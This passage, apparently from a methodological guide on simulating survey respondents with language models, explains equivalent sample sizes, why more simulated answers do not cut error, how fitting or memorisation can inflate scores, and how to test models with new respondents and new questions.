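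These values are useful for comparing models but are probably too high to read as numbers of people. The theory linking $k/C$ to a pool of people applies to narrower intervals than those in the experiments, which include an extra allowance for small samples. With GPT-4o's value and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 0.6), the interval extends about 0.6 in each direction on a scale 2 wide. An ordinary 95 percent interval from 58 real people would extend 0.15. By this rough calculation, a pool of five or six people could produce GPT-4o's result. For the mathematics questions, a value of 20 corresponds to an interval of at least 52 percentage points in each direction, which excludes hardly any possible values.

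The result also depends on a model's worst questions. With 231 calibration questions, the method allows five misses, so a sixth miss stops $k$ from rising. A model that is excellent on most topics but badly wrong on a few will get a low $k$.

### Why more simulated answers do not help

Drawing more answers from a model does not reduce the model's own error, as the experiment with German party preferences showed, but it makes the result look more precise. If a model is 10 points off, the typical error of its simulated survey is 11.2 points with 100 simulated people, 10.1 with 1,000 and 10.0 with 10,000. The margin of error, calculated in the usual way, falls much faster, from 9.8 points to 3.1 and then to 1.0.

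The survey firm Verasight found this pattern in a test reported in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulated ones failing. The test sampled adults from US census records and used regressions fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then assigned a probability to each answer the person could give. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

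The error varied greatly between questions. The table converts some of the results into the size of a simple random sample with the same average error. These sizes are upper limits because they are calculated for an even split between two options, where sampling error is largest.

| What the system estimated | Average error (points) | Equivalent raw sample |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 1.8 | 490 |
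| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 | 360 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 | 37 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 | 13 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 | 10 |
| All 16 questions, Democrats only | 13.8 | 8 |

The pattern makes sense, although a single question can come out well by luck. Party and ideology largely determine whether someone approves of Trump, and GPT-5.4's training data probably contain many polls on the subject. The Venezuela question concerned events after its training. Morris and colleagues also drew repeated samples of 1,000 from their real interviews to measure how far a poll of that size would be from the full data. The system came close to that distance only on the first two questions in the table.

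This system was less accurate for groups than for the country as a whole, because it placed Democrats and Republicans too close to an even split and the two errors partly cancelled in the national figure. A model's equivalent sample size for the whole population therefore does not apply to a group of 30 respondents, even though a model looks most useful for small groups like these.

### When a score beats the ceiling for the wrong reason

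A model that scores better than the noise ceiling has usually picked up some of the survey's own sampling error. The next table shows the effect on estimates for the 30 Black Republicans. It gives typical errors in percentage points, measured against the population, the original 30 answers, and the answers of 30 new people.

| Estimate | From the population | From the original sample | From a new sample |
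|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Compromise from shrinkage | 4.4 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| Regression's prediction alone | 5.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Copy of the survey's figure | 9.1 | 0 | 12.9 |

The copy ranks first and the perfect model third when they are scored against the original sample, but all four are ranked correctly when scored against the new one. The compromise from shrinkage also beats the perfect model on the original sample, because 23 percent of it comes from the figure it has to match. The compromise is a good estimate, but its score on the original sample isn't evidence of that.

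Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report a clear case of this in their second audit. They used their five-part measure to score both language models and a Gaussian copula, the statistical model described in the previous section. A copula fitted to the same employees it was scored against reached 0.927. In the first audit, real employees held out from the reference group had reached only 0.825, partly because there were just 53 of them. When the researchers fitted the copula only to people outside the test group, its score fell to 0.824. The copula still had some advantage in that comparison, because the 163 people it was fitted to were also among the 263 in the reference group.

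Verasight's test has a milder form of the problem. The regressions that assigned parties and past votes to the simulated people used the same 15,000 interviews that supplied the correct answers, although GPT-5.4 did not receive the answers it had to predict. The researchers also weighted the simulated people to match the political make-up of those interviews. If the interviews include too many Democrats, the simulated population does too, and the comparison will not reveal the error. This could have helped the system most on the two questions that depend most on party, which are also the two where it did best.

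Training data can have the same effect. Pew publishes its results, and OpinionQA makes the answers for single-trait groups easy to find. A model that had memorised them would reproduce Pew's sampling error along with public opinion. Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out that memorisation would make the models look more accurate than they are, so it cannot explain the models' poor results. GPT-4o-mini's error of 0.212 for single-trait groups also shows that the model was not simply reproducing the published tables.

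A model could be closer to the population than the survey is if it had learned from other polls. If it had averaged ten independent polls of the same size on a question, its sampling error would be less than a third of one poll's. Its score would then be good evidence of its accuracy on that question, but weak evidence of its accuracy on questions that nobody has asked.

Chance is the remaining explanation. On a single question, a perfect model does better than its own average about half the time. Over 40 independent questions with four equally popular options and 1,000 respondents, its mean distance has a standard deviation of 0.0014, so a mean of 0.019 or less would be unusual when the floor is 0.022. Testing many models makes a lucky score more likely. If 47 equally good models had independent scoring errors, the best score would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. Lukauskas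 and Šarkauskaitė warn that the top score among their 47 language models is too high for this reason.

### Testing with new people and new questions

Asking new people the same questions reveals a model that has copied the survey's sampling error, through fitting or memorisation, because its distance will rise, as it does for the copy in the table. A score that was good only by luck will also move back towards the model's true average.

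The new respondents' answers must not be in anything the model could have learned from. A model that has memorised a survey's published results can't be tested fairly on half of that survey's respondents, because their answers are part of those results. The memorised results would be only 0.71 times as far from that half's answers as a perfect model would be. A later survey avoids this problem, but opinions may have changed by then.

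New questions test whether a model can do without earlier polls on the same subject. A model that has seen many polls about Trump will continue to do well with new respondents, but this is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar topic. The Baltimore study described earlier dealt with this problem by registering its predictions before the survey began. A larger error on new questions may be due to memorisation of earlier polls, or the new questions may be harder. Scoring a simple baseline, such as a uniform guess, on both sets of questions helps to separate the two explanations.

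A researcher can test whether a model is closer to a group's opinion than a small survey is by using a large group that has already been surveyed. With 1,455 Republicans, for example, the researcher draws 30 at random as the small survey and uses the other 1,425 to represent all Republicans. The researcher then compares both the model and the small survey with the larger group over many questions and many draws. Repeating this with 50, 100 and 200 people shows at what size the raw sample becomes closer than the model. That size directly measures how many respondents the model is worth for that group. Like any split of a single survey, this test covers only sampling error.
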